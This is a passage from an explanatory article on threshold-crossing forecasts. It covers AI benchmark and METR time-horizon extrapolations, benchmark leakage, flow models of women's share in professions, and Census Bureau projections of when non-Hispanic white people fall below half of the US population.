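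Forecasts of later dates take longer to check, which creates a less obvious bias. Suppose thousands of forecasters each study a different share, and every share behaves like the invented series, with a true drift of 0.015 a year on the logit scale. Each forecaster estimates the drift from 40 past changes. About 6% of them overestimate it by enough to forecast that the share will reach 45% within 40 years.

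After 40 years, the only forecasts that have come due are those that named a date within that period. With this drift, a share has about a 7% chance of reaching 45% in 40 years, so about 93% of those forecasts will have failed, all by naming a date that was too early. Yet roughly half of all the forecasters underestimated the drift and named a date that was too late. Most of their errors can't be seen yet, because the share hasn't reached 45% and the forecast date hasn't arrived.

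Forecasters tend to publish dates mainly for steep trends, which adds to this bias. A trend that is steep because of luck or a temporary burst of change, as in the women's marathon, is likely to slow after the forecast.

A fairer test would include every forecast made by a certain date, including forgotten ones, and compare the share with the forecast at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the crossing. Forecasters can make this easier by publishing the expected share for the next decade. For example, the Forum's 2026 trend implies a score of about 72% in 2036. But with a yearly standard deviation of 0.4 points, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 69% to 75%, so even ten years without progress would not clearly contradict the forecast.

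## Forecasts of when AI systems reach a benchmark score

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The score is usually the share of tasks a system solves, so a forecaster can extend its trend to a threshold, as with women's share of authorship. But benchmark scores rise much faster. The best score can gain 20 percentage points or more in a year, so the predicted dates arrive within months.

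### Choosing what to extrapolate

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the best scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, Cybench takes its tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. A system can score above 1, so the score is not strictly a share.

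They first compared six ways of making such a forecast. The two simplest fit an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to either the system's release date or the computing used to train it. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability from release date or computing, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two systems. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarizes a system's scores on several benchmarks.

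To back-test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and finally used three groups to forecast the fourth. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, averaged over six older benchmarks and counting only the leading models in each test:

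| Route to the score | From release date | From computing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The back-test covered few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so it is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, which are public for almost every leading system.

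The forecast models Elo as a straight line in date and the score as an S-curve in Elo, so the logit of the score is a straight line in date. It therefore has the same shape as the forecast for the invented series. Early data cannot determine the S-curve's ceiling, so Pimpale and colleagues assumed ceilings of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and 1.67 for RE-Bench.

### How the forecasts turned out

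For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the main forecast used the best published results. For RE-Bench, only results from systems run with little tuning were available. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the actual scores, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people:

| Benchmark | Fitted curve, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
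|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts from the curve and the survey were both too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Only the survey's forecast was close for RE-Bench, where the actual score covers five of the seven problems.

We can convert these errors into time by reconstructing each curve from its January score and its published crossing date. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were about three months behind their curve, those on Cybench about six months ahead, and those on RE-Bench nearly a year and a half ahead. The three results are not independent, because the same few companies built the leading systems.

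Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 90%. Their central date was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was still 80.9% in late February, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By June 9, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 95%, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The central date was therefore wrong by about three months at most.

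The central forecast for RE-Bench reaching a score of 1 was around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score passed 1 about a year before the central date. That is inside the interval, but an interval almost eight years wide is likely to contain the actual date. For Cybench, the central date for reaching 90% was also December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A year before that date, the highest score was eight percentage points below 90%.

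All three intervals are lopsided in the usual way, extending much further after the central date than before it.

Forecasters who relied more on judgment also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

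### A record that cannot fall

These forecasts are about the best score so far, which can never fall. It can cross a threshold only once, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the first crossing and the last.

However, the best score on a benchmark rises in jumps. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's February report, then by 14 points in less than four months. An ARIMA model is a poor fit for a best score, which can never fall, because the model's random shocks are as likely to lower the level as to raise it. The exact date the score reaches a threshold also depends on when a company releases its next system.

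A record score is also partly luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be higher than what the same system would get on another attempt. Averaging repeated runs reduces this problem. Anthropic averaged five runs for most of the scores in its June report, according to Digital Applied.

### A ceiling that can move

A benchmark with faulty tasks has an effective ceiling below 100%. OpenAI had experienced engineers check 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its systems had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution would usually fail.

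If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the ceiling would be about 84%. Epoch AI cites estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. If the record starts at 80.9% and initially rises at the forecast curve's pace for that score, it would reach the 90% threshold in about 5 months with a ceiling of 100%, in 9 or 10 months with a ceiling of 91%, and never with a ceiling of 90% or less.

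Yet a score of 95% means failing only 25 of the 500 problems, so Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. A stronger system may be better at guessing what a badly written test requires, and it may also have had access to the answer.

The problems come from public software projects, whose code and release notes are common training data. OpenAI tested three leading systems and found that all three, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the system's written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out, along with the approximate software version that had introduced it.

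Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can get, and leaked answers raise it again, so the best score can cross a threshold without programming ability improving as much. The forecast of March 2026 was nearly right about the published score, but part of the rise may have come from leaked answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for this reason and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

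In late 2026, SWE-bench Verified therefore has little room left to separate strong systems. Claude Fable 5 also scores 95% on the independent leaderboard vals.ai, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which lists it at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Leakage may contribute to the gap, but the problems in SWE-bench Pro are also harder.

### Effort and spending

A benchmark score also depends on how hard people try to get a good result. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a few simple tools and got about 33%. Another team used the same model with more elaborate software and got 62.2%. On the main forecast curve, that difference equals about eight months of progress.

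Pimpale and colleagues separately forecast that systems run with their simple tools would score 54% in January 2026 and reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than in their main forecast. Even the lower scores of 74% that *AI in 2025* reports for two leading systems in late 2025 were 20 points above the January 2026 forecast, but the comparison is fair only if those systems ran with equally simple tools.

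Spending on computing affects the trend. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs doubled about every nine months. A curve fitted to release dates includes the effect of that growth without measuring it, so extending the curve assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending. Pimpale and colleagues also drew most of their data from before companies began training systems to reason at length before answering, and they warned that this change might make progress faster. Scores on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning, but scores on SWE-bench Verified don't.

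### Forecasting the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon, which has no 100% ceiling. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-curve to a system's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance is 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this length and extended it to tasks that take a person one month, or 167 working hours. The 80% interval for when AI systems would reach that length was mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as the start of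 2027.

The calculation is again a gap divided by a slope:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current length)

In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/4.82), or about 5.1 doublings. The wait then depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time. The first three rates below come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about METR's revised estimates in early 2026:

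| Years that set the slope | Doubling time | Wait from late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 2.9 years |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 2.6 years |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 1.9 years |
| 2024 onward, revised estimates | about 110 days | 1.5 years |

The central date therefore ranges from mid-2027 to late 2028.

### How well METR can measure the length

METR's estimates for individual systems are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 3.5 doublings above the lower end, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

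METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) separates some of the causes of this uncertainty. METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. A different mix of tasks could often halve or double the estimates. Reasonable alternatives to the S-curve lower the 50% time horizon of recent systems by up to 35%, and raise the length of task they complete 80% of the time by up to 100%.

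These errors have a fairly small effect on the crossing date. If every estimate is twice as high as it should be, the slope doesn't change and the date is too early by one doubling time, which is between four and seven months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could be affected if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this has not been tested.

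Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date without changing the slope much. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's original data gave a doubling time of 213 days at 80% success and 212 days at 50%. If a system's 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% time horizon, the 80% horizon will reach any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon does.

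In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to the easier range could be too steep for longer tasks.

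So far, though, forecasts based on the long-run trend have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that this trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and chose a median forecast of 24 hours. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's interval is wide enough that the actual jump could have been much smaller or larger than measured.

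The tasks were also becoming too easy to show how far the best systems had progressed. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even with the longer tasks, METR labeled estimates above 16 hours unreliable in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It could not have used such a suite to confirm that a system had crossed the 167-hour threshold.

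In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems remained weaker at work requiring judgment. The systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

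### Faster or slower than exponential

A straight line on the logarithmic scale assumes a constant doubling time. The main argument for expecting doubling times to shorten is that AI systems now help build their successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

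There is also a mathematical reason the time horizon could grow faster than exponentially. If a system's log-odds of success on a task of length t are α − β log t, its 50% time horizon is the length at which log t = α/β. As β approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, even if the chance of success on any given task improves only moderately. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that this could happen within a finite time, but acknowledges that estimates of β are noisy and favors extrapolating the time horizon directly.

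The recent speedup may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speedup on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. It adds that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

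*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. The internal data come from messier work than METR's tasks, so they are better evidence about when AI will do such work than about whether the benchmark trend will continue.

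The effect of a changing pace depends on how far away the threshold is. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes and assumes that the first doubling takes four months:

| Later doublings | Wait for one-month tasks (167 hours) | Wait for one-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 17 months | 24 months |
| All take four months | 20 months | 35 months |
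| Each takes 10% more time than the last | 25 months | 52 months |

The fastest and slowest cases are eight months apart for one-month tasks and more than two years apart for one-year tasks. In the fastest case, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so the formula must stop describing real systems before then.

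## Models of the process behind the share

Every forecast described so far extends a curve through past values of a share or a score. A forecaster can instead model the people being counted. For example, women's share of a profession changes as people join and leave it, so a forecaster can make assumptions about those flows and calculate the share from them.

### Counting entries and exits

If a workforce stays the same size, the yearly change in women's share is

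change in share = turnover × (women's share of entrants − women's share of leavers)

where turnover is the fraction of the workforce that leaves and is replaced each year.

Suppose that women make up 25% of every age group in a workforce, that every career lasts exactly 35 years, and that from today half of all entrants are women. Each year 1/35 of the workforce turns over, so the share rises by (50 − 25)/35, or about 0.71 percentage points a year. It reaches 45% after 28 years and 50% after 35, when the last of today's workers retire. It then stops rising, because half of the people leaving are now women too. The forecaster gets both the slope and the ceiling from these assumptions instead of choosing them.

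A time-series model would miss this rise. Women's share of the workforce has been flat at 25%, so the model would forecast 25% for every future year.

Extending a trend can also predict a crossing that never comes. Suppose women's share of entrants rose steadily from 10% to 40% over the past 35 years and now stays at 40%. Women are again 25% of the workforce, and that share has recently been rising by about 0.86 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 45% in 23 years. But if women and men have equally long careers, the share levels off at 40%.

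The table also shows how much the pattern of exits matters:

| Women's share of entrants from today | Women in today's workforce | Exits | Share reaches 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% at every age | after exactly 35 years | 28 years |
| 50% | from 10% of the oldest to 40% of the newest | after exactly 35 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 25% at every age | at random, one in 35 each year | 56 years |
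| 40% | from 10% of the oldest to 40% of the newest | after exactly 35 years | never |

The average career is 35 years in every row. Random exits double the wait in the first row because many newcomers leave early while some existing workers stay much longer than 35 years. The share among all workers lags behind the share among entrants, which is also why Way and colleagues expected parity among all professors decades after parity among new ones.

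Models of real professions usually divide a career into stages, each with its own rates of promotion and departure. *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* points out that such models resemble the Leslie matrices biologists use to project animal populations from birth and survival rates at each age.

### Researcher population pyramids

A population pyramid is a chart of the number of women and men in each age group. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2025) builds pyramids for 58 countries from the publication records of 14.7 million authors. Instead of age, it uses the number of papers in an author's current unbroken run. A run ends when an author goes longer without publishing than a set limit, which differs by country and gender. Only about 2% of the gaps between papers exceed this limit.

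To project the pyramids, they calculated the number of authors with k papers next year as

new authors with k papers + sum over j of (authors with j papers this year × chance of moving from j to k)

Authors who stop publishing drop out of the sum. Nakajima and Mizuno counted the new authors in 2023 and estimated the chances from changes between 2022 and 2023, separately for women and men in each country. They then kept both fixed until 2050.

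The table shows women's share of all active authors and of senior authors, defined as those with a run of at least 51 papers:

| Country | All authors, 2023 | All authors, 2050 | Senior authors, 2023 | Senior authors, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.7% | 58.9% | 35.3% | 57.3% |
| Germany | 46.6% | 53.6% | 23.0% | 47.8% |
| France | 46.4% | 47.0% | 31.3% | 48.2% |
| Japan | 35.8% | 44.9% | 13.3% | 32.9% |
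| Algeria | 47.2% | 52.2% | 13.2% | 19.3% |

In France, women's share of all authors hardly changes, but their share of senior authors rises by 17 points as today's younger authors publish more. In Algeria, women's share of senior authors stays below 20% even though women become a majority of all authors. In the United States, women's share of all authors rises above the parity band, which a curve capped at 50% could not show.

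Japan's share ends the 2040s a tenth of a point below the 45% threshold, after rising by 3.3 points in the 2030s and 1.7 in the 2040s. If the gain keeps halving each decade, the share will cross 45% around 2051. Raising the whole path by one point would move the crossing to about 2044, and lowering it by one point would move it to about 2065. As in a curve-based forecast, the slow rise makes the date uncertain, and the range of possible dates extends further on the late side.

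The projections have no uncertainty intervals, and they apply one year's transitions 27 times, so anything unusual about 2023 affects every later year. Fixing the number of new authors also slows the projected growth in active authors. In the United States, the number of active authors grew by 3.1% a year from 2010 to 2023, but it is projected to grow by only 0.7% a year from 2023 to 2030. If the number of new authors keeps growing, the overall share will move towards the newcomers' share faster than projected. Nakajima and Mizuno say that their assumption is unlikely to hold for several decades.

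### How far past intake explains the senior ranks

A flow model can also help explain a present share. Shaw and Stanton (2012), in *Leaks in the pipeline*, modeled American academic careers from undergraduate study to tenured professorship, using data from 1979 to 2006. They assumed that women and men were equally likely to advance at each stage, and compared the resulting shares with the real ones. Any shortfall remaining in the model is due to demographic inertia, the delay before changes among newcomers reach the senior ranks.

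In 2006, women were 19% of tenured professors in science and engineering, close to the model's 18%. The low share among tenured professors therefore reflected the low share among assistant professors in earlier years, rather than unequal chances of getting tenure.

Inertia did not explain the step from graduate school to a faculty post. Women were 28% of assistant professors, compared with 39% in the model. In mathematics and computer science, they were 17%, compared with 37%. The model can't show whether women applied less often or employers were less likely to hire them.

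Because of these gaps, a forecaster who assumed that women and men had equal chances at every stage would have predicted parity among professors too early. Keeping the 2006 chances fixed could have made the predicted date too late, because the gaps had been shrinking for three decades.

### Bias and preference for one's own group

Unlike the models so far, *Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies* (Clifton, Hill and colleagues, 2019) makes the chance of promotion depend on who already holds the senior posts. Homophily is a preference for being among similar people. In the model, people are more likely to seek promotion when their gender is better represented at the level above than at their current level. Employers may also be biased when choosing among applicants.

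Suppose that 40% of the people at one level are women, but men are twice as likely to apply for promotion. Women are then 0.4/(0.4 + 2 × 0.6), or 25%, of the applicants. The bias parameter b is the share of promotions that would go to women if half of the applicants were women. With b = 0.45, women's share of the promotions is

0.45 × 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.75) = 21%

Without bias or homophily, the share of women at every level moves towards 50%. Bias against women without homophily makes the shares settle below 50%, with the lowest at the top. Moderate homophily without bias can make the shares swing above and below 50% indefinitely, and strong homophily leads to a profession made up almost entirely of one gender.

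Clifton and colleagues fitted the model to 16 professions. They expect engineering and nursing to become dominated by one gender, and predict that academic chemistry, mathematics and computer science will never reach lasting parity, at least at the highest level. They expect medicine and law to reach it eventually. The table gives the time from 2018 until the highest level first comes within five points of parity:

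| Profession | Bias b | Homophily | Years until first within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic mathematics and statistics | 0.456 | 2.12 | more than 200, or never |
| Academic computer science | 0.489 | 4.49 | more than 200, or never |
| Law | 0.485 | 1.64 | more than 200, or never |
| Nursing | 0.228 | 7.74 | 134 |
| Academic chemistry | 0.415 | 2.72 | 30 |
| Medical practice | 0.523 | 0.34 | 26 |
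| Engineering practice | 0.496 | 4.82 | 9 |

Chemistry and engineering have dates even though they are predicted not to reach lasting parity, because a share can enter the band and leave it again. The table's figure for law is hard to reconcile with the prediction that law will eventually reach parity.

A simplified case shows how close law may be to the dividing line. Without homophily, and if only a small fraction of each level moves up, each step multiplies the odds that a person is a woman by b/(1 − b), where b is the bias. After four steps, starting from a population that is half women, a bias of 0.485 gives a long-run share of 44.0%, and a bias of 0.49 gives 46.0%. A difference of 0.005 in bias therefore determines whether the share ever reaches 45%. Clifton and colleagues likewise warn that a small change in bias can mean a share never reaches a threshold it would otherwise have reached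 within a few years.

For many professions, the past data are not precise enough to show whether parity is inevitable or may never come. Clifton and colleagues found no figures for how quickly people leave each level, so they started from educated guesses and adjusted them to fit the data. They also compared their model with the curve that Holman and colleagues used, which normally approaches 50%. The two fitted about equally well in nine of the 16 professions. Clifton and colleagues' model fitted better in six of the other seven, but it also had more parameters.

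### The Census Bureau's moving date

The US Census Bureau projects the year in which non-Hispanic white people, who were 58.9% of the population in 2022, will fall below half. This forecast date has also moved, even though the bureau has much better data on births, deaths and ages than anyone has on careers.

*Projecting Diversity* (Hogan, Ortman and Colby, 2015) describes the cohort-component method, which the Bureau uses. For each projected year, the method makes everyone a year older, subtracts expected deaths, adds net immigration, and adds births based on the number of women of each age.

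According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Census estimates released*, the 2008 projection put the crossing in 2042, eight years earlier than the 2004 projection. The table gives later dates too, along with alternatives for different levels of immigration:

| Projection | Main | High immigration | Low immigration | Constant immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2050 | | | |
| 2008, with alternatives from 2009 | 2042 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
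| 2012 | 2043 | 2041 | 2045 | 2046 |
| 2014 | 2044 | | | |
| 2017 | 2045 | | | |
| 2023 | by 2050 | | | |

Brookings' *Immigration and the Coming Majority Minority* reports that the constant-immigration projection with a crossing date of 2050 used about one million immigrants a year. The corresponding date in the 2012 series was 2046, although that series used only a little over 700,000 a year, according to *US white majority to linger if immigration slows* (2013). Lower immigration should delay the crossing, so changes in other inputs, such as a newer census, must have outweighed its effect. Brookings' *The US will become 'minority white' in 2045, Census projects* reports that the date moved from 2044 to 2045 because of lower projected immigration and slower growth in several minority groups.

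Newsday's *The Census Bureau sees an older, more diverse America in 2100* (2023) reports that the share falls below half by 2050 in the 2023 series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Projected to Begin Declining in Second Half of Century* (2023) gives a projected 2060 share of 42.7% with high immigration, 44.9% in the main series and 46.6% with low immigration. Straight lines from the 2022 share to these three values would cross 50% in about 2043, 2046 and 2049. With no immigration, the projected share is still 50.7% in 2060.

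These dates span a much shorter range than those for women in physics or computer science. In the main series, the white share falls by about 0.37 points a year and is only nine points above the threshold, so an error of one point in the share moves the date by less than three years. Much of the change is also already present in the age structure. The 2014 projection had children aged 5 to 17 crossing the threshold in 2021, but adults as a whole not until 2049. Brookings' *More than half of Americans under age 30* (2026) reports that most people under 30 now identify with a nonwhite race or ethnic group.

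The range of dates is not a prediction interval. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the alternatives in the 2012 series use the same birth and death rates and differ only in immigration, and the Bureau gives no probability that the true date lies between them. Immigration can also fall outside the chosen range. *U.S. Population Faces Historical Decline As Immigration Slows* (Michelle, 2026) reports that the population could shrink in 2026, whereas even the low-immigration scenario from 2023 has it growing until 2043. If immigration stays that low, the crossing will probably come later than in any scenario except the one with no immigration.

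### When the categories change

The date also depends on who counts as white. The Bureau's threshold is crossed when people who report white as their only race and are not Hispanic fall below half of the population. If the count also includes Hispanic people who report only white, the projected share in 2060 is 68.5% in the 2014 series. Adding everyone who reports white together with another race raises it to 74.3%.

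Even these wider definitions depend on the Bureau's decisions. In the 2010 census, 43.5% of Hispanic people chose none of the official races. Before making its projections, the Bureau assigned them one, which raised the number of Hispanic people counted only as white from 26.7 million to 44.6 million.

People also change how they describe themselves, but the projections assume that nobody changes category. Hogan and colleagues cite a comparison of the 2000 and 2010 censuses in which the number of people reporting both white and Black grew by 52% among those who were 40 to 44 in 2000. Immigration can't plausibly explain that much growth in a middle-aged group, so many of them had probably reported only one race in 2000.

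For children, the Bureau assumes the patterns it saw in 2010 will continue. More than a third of married Hispanic women born in the United States have a non-Hispanic husband, so the projected share depends on how their children and grandchildren identify. The official categories may also change; the Bureau's projections did not include Hispanic origin until 1986.

### Assumed rates instead of an assumed curve

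A flow model is most useful when a forecaster knows about a delay or wants to test a policy. For example, the study that compared its model to Leslie matrices projected what would happen if women and men left American faculties at equal rates. Women's overall share rose only slightly in the projection, so changes in hiring would matter more in most fields. An ARIMA model of the overall share can't make this projection because it doesn't separate hiring from departures.

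The cost is that the forecaster needs data on every flow and has to decide how each rate will change. In the 35-year example, the workforce is 25% women and reaches 45% after

35 × 20 / (women's share of entrants − 25) years

with the shares in percent. If the forecaster measures women's share of entrants as 48%, the wait is about 30 years. With a margin of error of six points, about the same as in the Computing Research Association's count of new assistant professors, the wait runs from 24 years to never. The assumed rate has taken over the role of the ceiling.

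Climate models likewise simulate the physical processes that affect sea ice instead of using curves as statistical forecasts do, but the dates they forecast depend on how accurately they represent those processes.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by fitting a time-series model to women's share of entrants and then using a flow model to calculate their share of the whole workforce. This works best over the next decade or two, while many of today's workers are still working. In the 35-year example, an error of ten points in the entrants' share changes the workforce share by only 2.9 points after ten years, but by the full ten points after 35.
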